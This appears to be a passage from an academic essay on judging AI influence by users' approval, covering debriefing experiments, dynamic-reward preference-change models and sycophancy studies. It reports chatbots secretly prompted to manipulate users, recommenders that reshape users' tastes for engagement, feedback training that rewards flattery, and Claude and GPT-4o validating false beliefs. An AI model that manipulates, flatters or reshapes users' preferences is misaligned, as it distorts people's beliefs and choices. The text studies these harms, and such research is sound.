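A debriefing that reveals the AI's goal lets the user judge with a fact that the operator kept from her, but it doesn't bring everyone to the same informed verdict. Smith and colleagues told participants the model's goal and that they had prompted it to use manipulative tactics. The control group's average intention to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7. Another 238 participants had talked to the same model through an interface that pointed out its tactics during the conversation, and their average after the debriefing was 2.81. Both groups now knew the goal, but they had learned about the manipulation at different times and had reacted differently to the model during their conversations.

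Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, come closest to a behavioural test of the timing question. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Each participant then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar, and made the same choice again after a debriefing that named the sponsored books.

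| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot shows them first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot argues for them | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot argues for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot argues for them and hides its intent | 40.7% | about −5 points |

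Before the debriefing, between 30 and 39 per cent of participants in each group kept their book, so a fall of five points means that, on balance, roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Most stood by their choice, which is fairly good evidence that people still wanted what the chatbot had sold them. It is weaker evidence that they approved of the chatbot's sales methods, because a reader can be annoyed at the chatbot and still want the book. The figures also include people who never picked a sponsored book.

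Those who gave up their book may have reasoned well, since a chatbot's praise for a thriller is a poor reason to expect a good read if someone told it to praise the book. They may also have been reacting against feeling manipulated, which is how Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop. The row with the warning and labels gives that interpretation some support. Those participants already knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, but the debriefing affected them as much as it affected people who had received no warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, because it presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation.

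The wording of a debriefing is therefore itself a source of bias. "The chatbot had instructions to recommend this book" and "the chatbot manipulated you" could describe the same conversation and get different answers. Sugden's point about Thomas applies here, because a debriefing is one more context in which a person forms a judgement. A debriefing deserves more attention than a website that merely stresses the opposite risks, because it supplies a relevant fact that somebody concealed. But researchers should get a first answer before they reveal anything. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's conversational strategies to participants in stages because knowing about them could have altered how people remembered the experience.

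### Weeks later

After some weeks the user can judge how things turned out. By then she may have forgotten what the chatbot said, grown used to her situation, or talked herself into liking a choice she can't reverse. She also has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that has happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counted regret in conversations with Claude only where users tied it to the AI's influence.

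Whether people followed an AI's advice is easier to measure than their verdict on it, but is a poor substitute. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British residents a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5 per cent of a control group who had only discussed their hobbies. People who followed the advice found it worth trying, but they may have regretted it afterwards. The personal advice produced no lasting gain in wellbeing over the chats about hobbies.

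Willingness to keep using a chatbot is also an imperfect measure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income. After eight weeks, these participants were slightly less willing than the control group to keep using it (0.11 standard deviations). Yet four in ten of them never had a conversation in which basic income came up. It would make little sense to ask that group whether they endorsed the chatbot's influence on their views, so researchers have to establish that a chatbot influenced users before asking whether they endorse the influence.

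### Dana's four answers

Suppose the company behind Dana's chatbot doesn't sell its service in the country she was moving to, and has told the chatbot to discourage subscribers from moving there. At four moments, a researcher asks her whether staying because of the chatbot would make her, or has made her, better or worse off. She answers on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

| When the researcher asks | Answer | Dana's reason |
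|---|---|---|
| The day before the conversation | −2 | She has wanted a job like this for years. |
| Right after it | +2 | She is relieved, and feels that the chatbot understood her. |
| A month later, after a debriefing | −3 | She turned the job down, and now learns that the company wanted to keep a subscriber. |
| A year later | +1 | She is calm, sleeps well and seldom thinks about the job. |

Dana answers sincerely every time, but the verdict on the conversation changes with each answer. The average is −0.5, which doesn't match her judgement at any point. The researcher has to choose which moment to use, and that choice settles whether the chatbot harmed her. The researcher's own values still have some influence, though less than if the researcher chose between calm and adventure on Dana's behalf.

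A test meant to catch manipulation that depends on a hidden motive should give the most weight to the user's answer after the debriefing and compare it with an earlier one. If her approval collapses once she learns the operator's goal, it depended on her not knowing that goal. Dana's −3 may still overstate the damage, because she is angry and doesn't yet know how her year at home will go.

The timing of the debriefing would also affect what happened to her. If the researcher had told her about the company's instruction on the first evening, she might have taken the job, and there would have been no year at home to judge. A study with many participants could account for this by randomly assigning people to an early or late debriefing. That is acceptable when the decision is about an e-book, but much harder to defend when the researcher is withholding a fact that might stop someone from giving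 up a career.

By the end of the year, Dana knows more about life at home than she ever has, but still nothing about the year she would have had abroad. She is also judging the conversation by preferences it helped form.

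## When the influence changes the person who judges

A user's approval is evidence that an influence did her good only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. That condition can fail when the influence changes what she wants, as with Mary and her default health plan. If Dana's chatbot was good enough at making her content to stay, she would have given it a +1 after a year whether or not staying was the better choice. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes this point about markets, arguing that satisfying a preference an AI platform has induced is not the same as helping a person flourish.

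Researchers can't reject every judgment that an influence helped to form. Suppose a student is bored by poetry when he enrolls in a poetry course and loves it by the end. He then judges the course by tastes it gave him, but most people would trust his later judgment over his earlier one. Researchers using a harm-based test therefore have to choose between a person's judgments before and after the influence.

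### A model in which preferences can change

Computer scientists often describe an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states *s* of the world, the actions *a* the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function R(*s*, *a*) that scores each action in each state. The reward function normally stays fixed, but *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on a variant called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which it can change.

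The variant adds a symbol, θ, for the person's state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(*s*, *a*), and an action can change θ as well as the world. In practice, R_θ is whatever a researcher would learn by asking the person, in that state of mind, to score every possible action. It reflects her moods, mistakes and biases as well as her values. She also scores actions that would happen when she is in a different state of mind. For example, a sober man can give a low score to being poured a sixth whisky later, even though he knows he will want it by then.

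A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A case is normatively unambiguous if at least one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Otherwise, it is normatively ambiguous. Dana's case is ambiguous because the best policy by her earlier preferences helps her leave, but the best policy by her later preferences helps her stay.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

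Bob has an AI assistant that can either leave him alone or influence him towards conspiracy theories. Natural Bob can't stand conspiracy theorists. Influenced Bob is one, and wants the influence to continue. They score each step as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts out natural. One step of influence turns him into influenced Bob, and further influence keeps him that way. Over three steps, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

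| Judge | Leave him alone three times | Influence him three times | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Influence him |
| Final Bob | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Influence him |

Mixing the two actions scores lower than the better policy for every judge. If Bob is left alone, his final self is still natural Bob, so the first column never changes. Under the influence policy, the final judge is the converted Bob, who in retrospect gives the maximum score even to the step that natural Bob hated.

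The moment-by-moment verdict also depends on how long the study lasts. Over two steps, influence scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving Bob alone scores 20, so influence looks like a mistake. From the third step on, influence has the higher total. In simple models like this one, a long enough study will always favor influence if the person's average score settles at a higher level after it than it could ever reach without it. In other cases, the verdict changes more than once. In one worked example, where the pleasure of being influenced wears off, influence scores higher only when the study lasts between 6 and 15 steps.

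Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles asking final Bob, because raters score a reply after reading it. The training can then reward a model for winning raters over by flattery or by hiding information. Research on real conversations can also miss an AI's influence when the user stays convinced. The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* list signs that an AI has distorted a user's values, such as feeling "talked into" a moral position or adopting the AI's framing and later rejecting it. These signs help to separate distortion from ordinary moral development, but they appear only if the user comes to feel uneasy.

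Someone could defend the moment-by-moment total by saying that influenced Bob really does enjoy his life more, and that he is the one living it. This assumes that a point on natural Bob's scale is worth the same as a point on influenced Bob's. Suppose a woman rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, but once she has been influenced, she rates everything more generously and the scores become 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for three steps adds up to 15. Influencing her twice and then leaving her alone adds up to 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Yet both versions of her would rather the assistant left her alone throughout (15 against 5 on the first scale, 75 against 65 on the second). A companion app that made its users more generous with their ratings could do well in a study for the same reason.

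### Derek, the reluctant poet

Relying on the initial self's judgment can also go wrong, even though it seems safe in Bob's case. In a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

In the model, Derek the unhappy poet scores his life at −10 per step. Suppose ambitious Derek, the initial self, would score the same life at +10 (a number invented here for illustration). Three steps of poetry then total +30 by ambitious Derek's scoring and −30 by that of the poet who lives through them. If only the initial self's scores count, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as it can, however miserable he is. Someone who thinks achievement matters more than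 happiness might accept this, but that is a view about what makes a life good, and the initial-self rule was attractive partly because it seemed not to require such a view.

Even an assistant that scores everything by the user's original preferences can have a reason to change them. It has one in Derek's case because the life his original self values most happens to turn him into someone else. The same thing happens with a man called Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. An assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Charlie's original self gives the result a perfect score of 0, up from −1, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

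The choice of starting point is also arbitrary. If researchers recruit Bob after his conversion, his "initial" self is the conspiracy theorist. An assistant that serves this self would keep him convinced and pull him back if he began to doubt. Surveying him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, since he would keep asking to stay as he is.

### Eight objectives

An objective defines the total that the AI should maximise. Most of the eight objectives below assign a judge θ to each step and add up the judges' scores. In the table, θ₀ is the person's initial state of mind, θₜ is her state of mind at step *t*, and "inaction" means the AI does nothing.

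| Objective | Who judges step *t* | Study design it resembles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | θₜ, the self at that step | Live ratings throughout | Favors turning people into higher raters |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Survey afterwards | Gives the AI a free hand to win the user over |
| Initial reward | θ₀ | Survey beforehand | Can lock people in, or make them miserable for an old goal |
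| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had at step *t* under inaction, weighted by probability | Control group judges the treated group's outcomes | Gives up on improving people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | θₜ, but only policies under which preferences evolve exactly as under inaction are allowed | Live ratings, provided both groups' preferences develop alike | Rules out education and therapy that change what people want |
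| Myopic reward | θₜ, with no planning beyond the next step | Thumbs-up on a single reply | Still rewards clickbait and flattery |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects | Panel or expert scoring by a fixed standard | Somebody has to select the self |
| Unanimity | Every possible self, each with a veto | Survey of every self the user could become | Often allows nothing but inaction |

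Kanwal and Tran note that existing training methods already implicitly favor people's preferences at one time over their preferences at another. Learning from demonstrations favors people's early preferences, learning from human feedback favors later ones, and recommender systems favor whatever engages people at the moment.

None of the simpler objectives handles both Bob and Derek well. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob, while initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward do the opposite. Under final reward, the best policy for Derek is to push him through years of poetry and stop just before the survey, because in the model his ambition then returns and he can look back on those years with pride. A designer could pick the right privileged self for each man by hand, perhaps natural Bob and unhappy Derek. The designer could also choose an idealized, better-informed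 self, but the real person may never be able to become that self. Without such hand-picking, only the constrained objective and the unanimity rule leave both men alone.

### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule tries to avoid choosing a judge by letting all of them vote. A policy π passes only if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ the person could come to have

EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ would expect to give policy π. If several policies pass, the rule selects one where no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. The rule allows any influence that none of the person's selves would consider worse than having no AI.

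This rule would allow pill reminders for Sunstein's Luke, as long as no later version of him would object to them. It forbids Bob's conversion, because natural Bob scores conversion at −300 and inaction at 30. It also forbids the chatbot that makes its users rate more generously, which would have been acceptable under the moment-by-moment total.

But any one self can veto a change that all the others would welcome. A pupil who finds algebra pointless can block a tutor who would make her love it, even if every later version of her would be grateful. A compulsive gambler can block a chatbot that would help him stop. Doing nothing always passes, since the rule compares every option with doing nothing, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it in many real situations. That recommendation may be right for some products. If no version of the user would clearly gain from an AI system,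 its designers could reasonably ask whether to build it.

Treating inaction as the safe option is itself a value judgement, and an odd one when the user is a gambler who is losing his house. The rule also requires a list of which of the user's possible selves can veto a policy. The model normally includes every state of mind that some policy could bring about, so the more ways an AI could change a person, the more selves have a veto. A designer could add selves that no policy would produce, such as a perfectly informed one, but each addition makes the rule stricter and needs a justification.

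### Judging by how preferences would have changed anyway

The natural shifts objective comes from research on recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to account for how people change without an algorithm's influence. Ideally, they would have compared a recommender's users with people who could see and take in all available content for themselves. Since nobody can do that, they used a recommender that picks content at random as the baseline, and called the changes under it "natural preference shifts".

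They then asked how much users would have valued the items they chose if their tastes had developed naturally. A large gap between that value and the value by the tastes they actually acquired suggests that the recommender made them want what it supplied. The experiment used simulated users, and its designers made people with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a recommender that plans ahead a reason to move everybody towards those tastes. These are the total values over ten rounds:

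| Recommender | By the tastes users acquired | By their initial tastes | By their natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement by giving people things they would otherwise have disliked. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30 per cent, and the gap between acquired and natural tastes shrank from 8.58 to 0.71. Part of the improvement is to be expected, because the training rewarded the recommender for doing well on all three measures. Still, the experiment shows that a recommender can score high by users' current tastes and very low by the tastes they would otherwise have had, and that a designer can train against this while keeping most of the engagement.

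The method needs a model of how tastes change and how people choose, and the researchers warn that real users would be more complicated. A human study could replace the simulation with a control group, but the system could not influence its members, even indirectly through friends who used it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from single users to whole populations, where such a group would be hard to find.

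Estimating the natural self perfectly would not make it a good judge. Derek would stay ambitious if left alone, so the natural shifts objective also leads to him writing poetry. The natural Dana took the job, got through the miserable winter and came to like her harder life. She would probably say that the chatbot did harm. But her year abroad shaped her preferences as much as the year at home shaped the other Dana's, and it's not obvious why the absence of a chatbot should make her verdict the right one. A user who would naturally have become an alcoholic is an even less promising judge of the chatbot that kept him sober.

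### Requiring the final self to approve

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and they try to set limits on how. In their proposal an AI maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, resembles the final-reward objective. It requires

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's state of mind at the time of evaluation, D measures how dissatisfied that self is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

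This constraint would protect Derek, since the unhappy poet would reject what the assistant did to him. It would not protect Bob, because after three steps of influence he is a convinced conspiracy theorist who would not change a thing, so D is zero. Using the final verdict as a constraint is somewhat better than using it as the goal, because the AI gains nothing by pushing approval past the limit. But the AI can still meet the limit by changing the person who judges. The result also depends on when the evaluation happens. Going by Dana's answers, her chatbot would fail after a month and could pass after a year.

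The proposal therefore depends on its other constraints. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI may move a person's preferences away from a baseline path. A tight limit could save Bob, but it would restrict good and bad changes of the same size equally. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it, and lowered their belief by a similar amount on average when arguing against it. A limit based only on the size of the change would treat these conversations much the same.

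A constraint called epistemic integrity would distinguish them by forbidding the AI from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This is the best protection the proposal offers Bob, but only if his assistant converts him with falsehoods and someone can establish what is false. Kanwal and Tran deliberately limit the constraint to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement.

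Dana's chatbot could satisfy it without saying anything untrue. The first winter abroad really would have been lonely, and her partner really was kind. Another constraint, inner coherence, is that a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values should support one another. Dana might meet this one better after the conversation than before, because she no longer wants the job that clashed with her relationship. The last constraint favors keeping a person's options open when the AI is unsure what the person wants. It counts against a chatbot that lets the job offer lapse, but leaving her partner would also have closed an option. Whether the chatbot passes could then depend on how much influence the designer allows and how much weight the lost job carries.

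Kanwal and Tran's proposal needs a standard of a person's interests before anyone can apply it. They leave the baseline, the tolerances and the measures of distance unspecified, and they describe their constraints as normative choices that are "not uniquely correct". They also say that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. Their target, the person's true wellbeing, includes both satisfied preferences and "objective dimensions of human flourishing".

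### Bob's numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge turns her into energised Diana, who scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged.

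Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, and the actions change her in the same way. Any rule based only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores must therefore treat the two cases alike. A rule that protects natural Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist also leaves Diana on the couch. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

They can defend that answer by pointing out that conspiracy theories are usually false, that exercise is good for people, or that Diana's energised self is closer to who she really is. A designer could distinguish the cases by writing any of these reasons into the model, but would first have to decide that the reason counts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) encounters the same problem with people whose answers to moral questions shifted over time. An AI should arguably follow the later answers if they reflect better-formed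 preferences, and ignore them if people had stopped weighing all the information. The shift alone doesn't show which happened, or how much careful thought a preference needs before it deserves to count.

Mathematics can show what follows from each choice of judge, including consequences few people would have guessed, such as Derek's, but it can't settle which judge to choose, because that depends on values that people don't all share. Some people would leave Diana on the couch as well, because she is an adult and has said she doesn't want to be nudged.

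## Users who approve of harmful validation

Bob's conversion is an extreme example of an influence that wins the approval of the person it changes. Telling people that they are right is a much more common example. Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is a good test of any standard based on user approval, because people usually like it and there is now a fair amount of evidence about its other effects on them.

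### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models side with people who ask for advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. The Decoder describes one case in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

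Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had condemned and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on seven-point scales were after flattery than after criticism.

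| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
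| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply changed the effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of the criticised group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the flattered group.

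A company that asked these participants for their verdict right after the conversation would conclude that the flattering model was better. Participants often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it only repeated their own view. Many seem to have approved of it in the mistaken belief that its advice was impartial.

The live chat is the most realistic of the experiments but the hardest to interpret, because nobody established who had been in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations so that people's opinions could change. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the critical model was the misleading one. The reported percentages also imply that the flattered group's average willingness to repair was still slightly above the middle of the scale.

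The comparison also had no neutral model as a baseline, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore can't show how much of each difference comes from flattery making people feel more in the right and how much from criticism making them feel less so.

### Neutral models and warning labels

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a follow-up, reports an experiment in which 1,099 people had a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so the two results can both be right. But they give some reason to think that the gap between flattery and neutrality is smaller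 than the gap between flattery and criticism. In the same team's three-week trial with 1,364 people, however, users of the sycophantic model found their conversations with it more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

People may also approve of validation more because they dislike cool or critical advisers than because they like praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with several versions of an AI. They rated the "objective" version lower for respect than the most sycophantic version, with averages of 3.66 and 4.47, and were less satisfied with it. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version may already have been somewhat flattering, as the models in Cheng and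 colleagues' tests were.

If people approve of flattery only because they don't notice it, a warning should change their minds. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic model about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the model might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about damage to relationships and wellbeing, a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, or no banner.

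Both warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the model, their sense that it was objective and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the results don't rule out a small improvement. People who read the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

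Approval of the chatbot therefore seems to depend partly on users not knowing that it flatters them. The experiment can't show how much, because every participant talked to a sycophantic model. It does show that asking people what they think of a chatbot is a poor way to find out how it has affected them, since the warnings made people trust the chatbot less without making them noticeably less sure that they had been right.

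### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

An experiment that assigns people to a flattering model can't show how often harmful validation happens in ordinary use. Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during a week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?* they define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that:

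1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect her own values;
3. her actions are misaligned with her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't what she values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. The researchers define values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences, and they think each person has to discover her own. People disagree about whether "authentic values" is a neutral notion. Deferring to someone doesn't count as disempowerment in itself, since a patient who follows her doctor's advice may be getting exactly what she cares about.

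A single transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot (beliefs), or the user might leave all her moral decisions to the AI (value judgements). More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient measure of agreement on a four-level scale.

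Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the severe forms of the other two were rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. When beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was flattery. Claude seldom made things up, but it often agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" to people who believed someone was watching them.

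The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, possibly because people rarely notice such changes or don't mention them to the chatbot.

### Regret and continued belief

Users reacted differently to distorted actions and distorted beliefs. In a cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, usually to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another cluster of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had supported, and most continued to believe them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational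 messages as a result, and some lost money.

The ratings show a similar split. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in their beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made value judgements against their own values.

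One plausible reason for the difference is that someone who sends an out-of-character message to an ex may get blocked within the hour, while someone who believes in a plot against her can treat almost any event as further proof. The difference is also partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by looking for expressions of regret. They probably wouldn't have counted a man who sent an equally out-of-character message but was pleased with the reply. The figures therefore don't show what proportion of people regret sending AI-written messages. The result for beliefs is more informative, since the method didn't require those users to be satisfied.

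To see how little a thumbs-up may then prove, suppose that 5 per cent of conversations are harmful, and that users approve of 80 per cent of the harmless ones and 20 per cent of the harmful ones. The chance that an approved conversation is harmful is then

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 1.3%

If users instead approve of 85 per cent of the harmful ones, the figure is about 5.3 per cent, slightly higher than before any ratings. These numbers are invented, but the Claude ratings resemble the second case more than the first.

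The ratings have several weaknesses as evidence. Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a positive one may reflect something other than the validation. The ratings also don't show how the same users would have rated a less flattering reply. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision months later and never told Claude.

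They then tested whether the usual training methods would discourage this behaviour. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 possible replies for each, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from samples of increasing size. Selecting from a larger sample imitates stronger training.

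The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, had little effect on how common disempowering replies were, although users' ratings alone might have suggested an increase. The model that labelled replies as disempowering sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped to make the model more sycophantic. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight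 to the users' response. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and called the decision to launch it "the wrong call".

OpenAI said in its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, collected later. In its follow-up post, OpenAI went further and promised to block launches over worrying behaviour even when users in tests liked the model.

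On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The company restored GPT-4o within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed (OpenAI, 2026). The retirement took effect on 13 February (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The protesters wanted the model they had used before and after the April update, not the update itself, which lasted only a few days.

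Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user complained, "Taking away user choice is like a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to sort the reasons given in about 23,000 of them. Each of these posts could count towards two categories.

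| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

These views come from committed protesters, who posted from 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample and only 381 in Lai's. But many of their reasons are more considered than a thumbs-up. Most of these people could compare GPT-4o with its successor, whereas Dana couldn't compare her two possible years. A writer who says the new model is worse at helping with stories may be correct.

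Some observers instead see users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. That could well be true of some users. As a general rule, though, it would mean that the more strongly people defended a model, the worse it must have been for them, and nothing they said could count in its favor.

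OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. Neither reason is about protecting users from themselves, so the retirement was not clearly paternalistic. A change in September 2025 was more so. After it, Wu recounts, ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. If the purpose was to protect those users, OpenAI was overriding their choice for their own good. That may be justified for someone in a crisis, but is harder to justify for an adult who is sad about a breakup and prefers how GPT-4o talks about it.

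### Whose loss is a missing apology?

Cheng and colleagues describe lower willingness to repair a conflict as a harm. They measured this willingness by asking participants how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. Treating lower scores as worse makes sense for the imagined conflicts if one accepts the forum's verdict that the person was in the wrong. It makes less sense for a woman who apologises every time her brother shouts at her. If a chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong, her score falls, and many people would say the conversation did her good.

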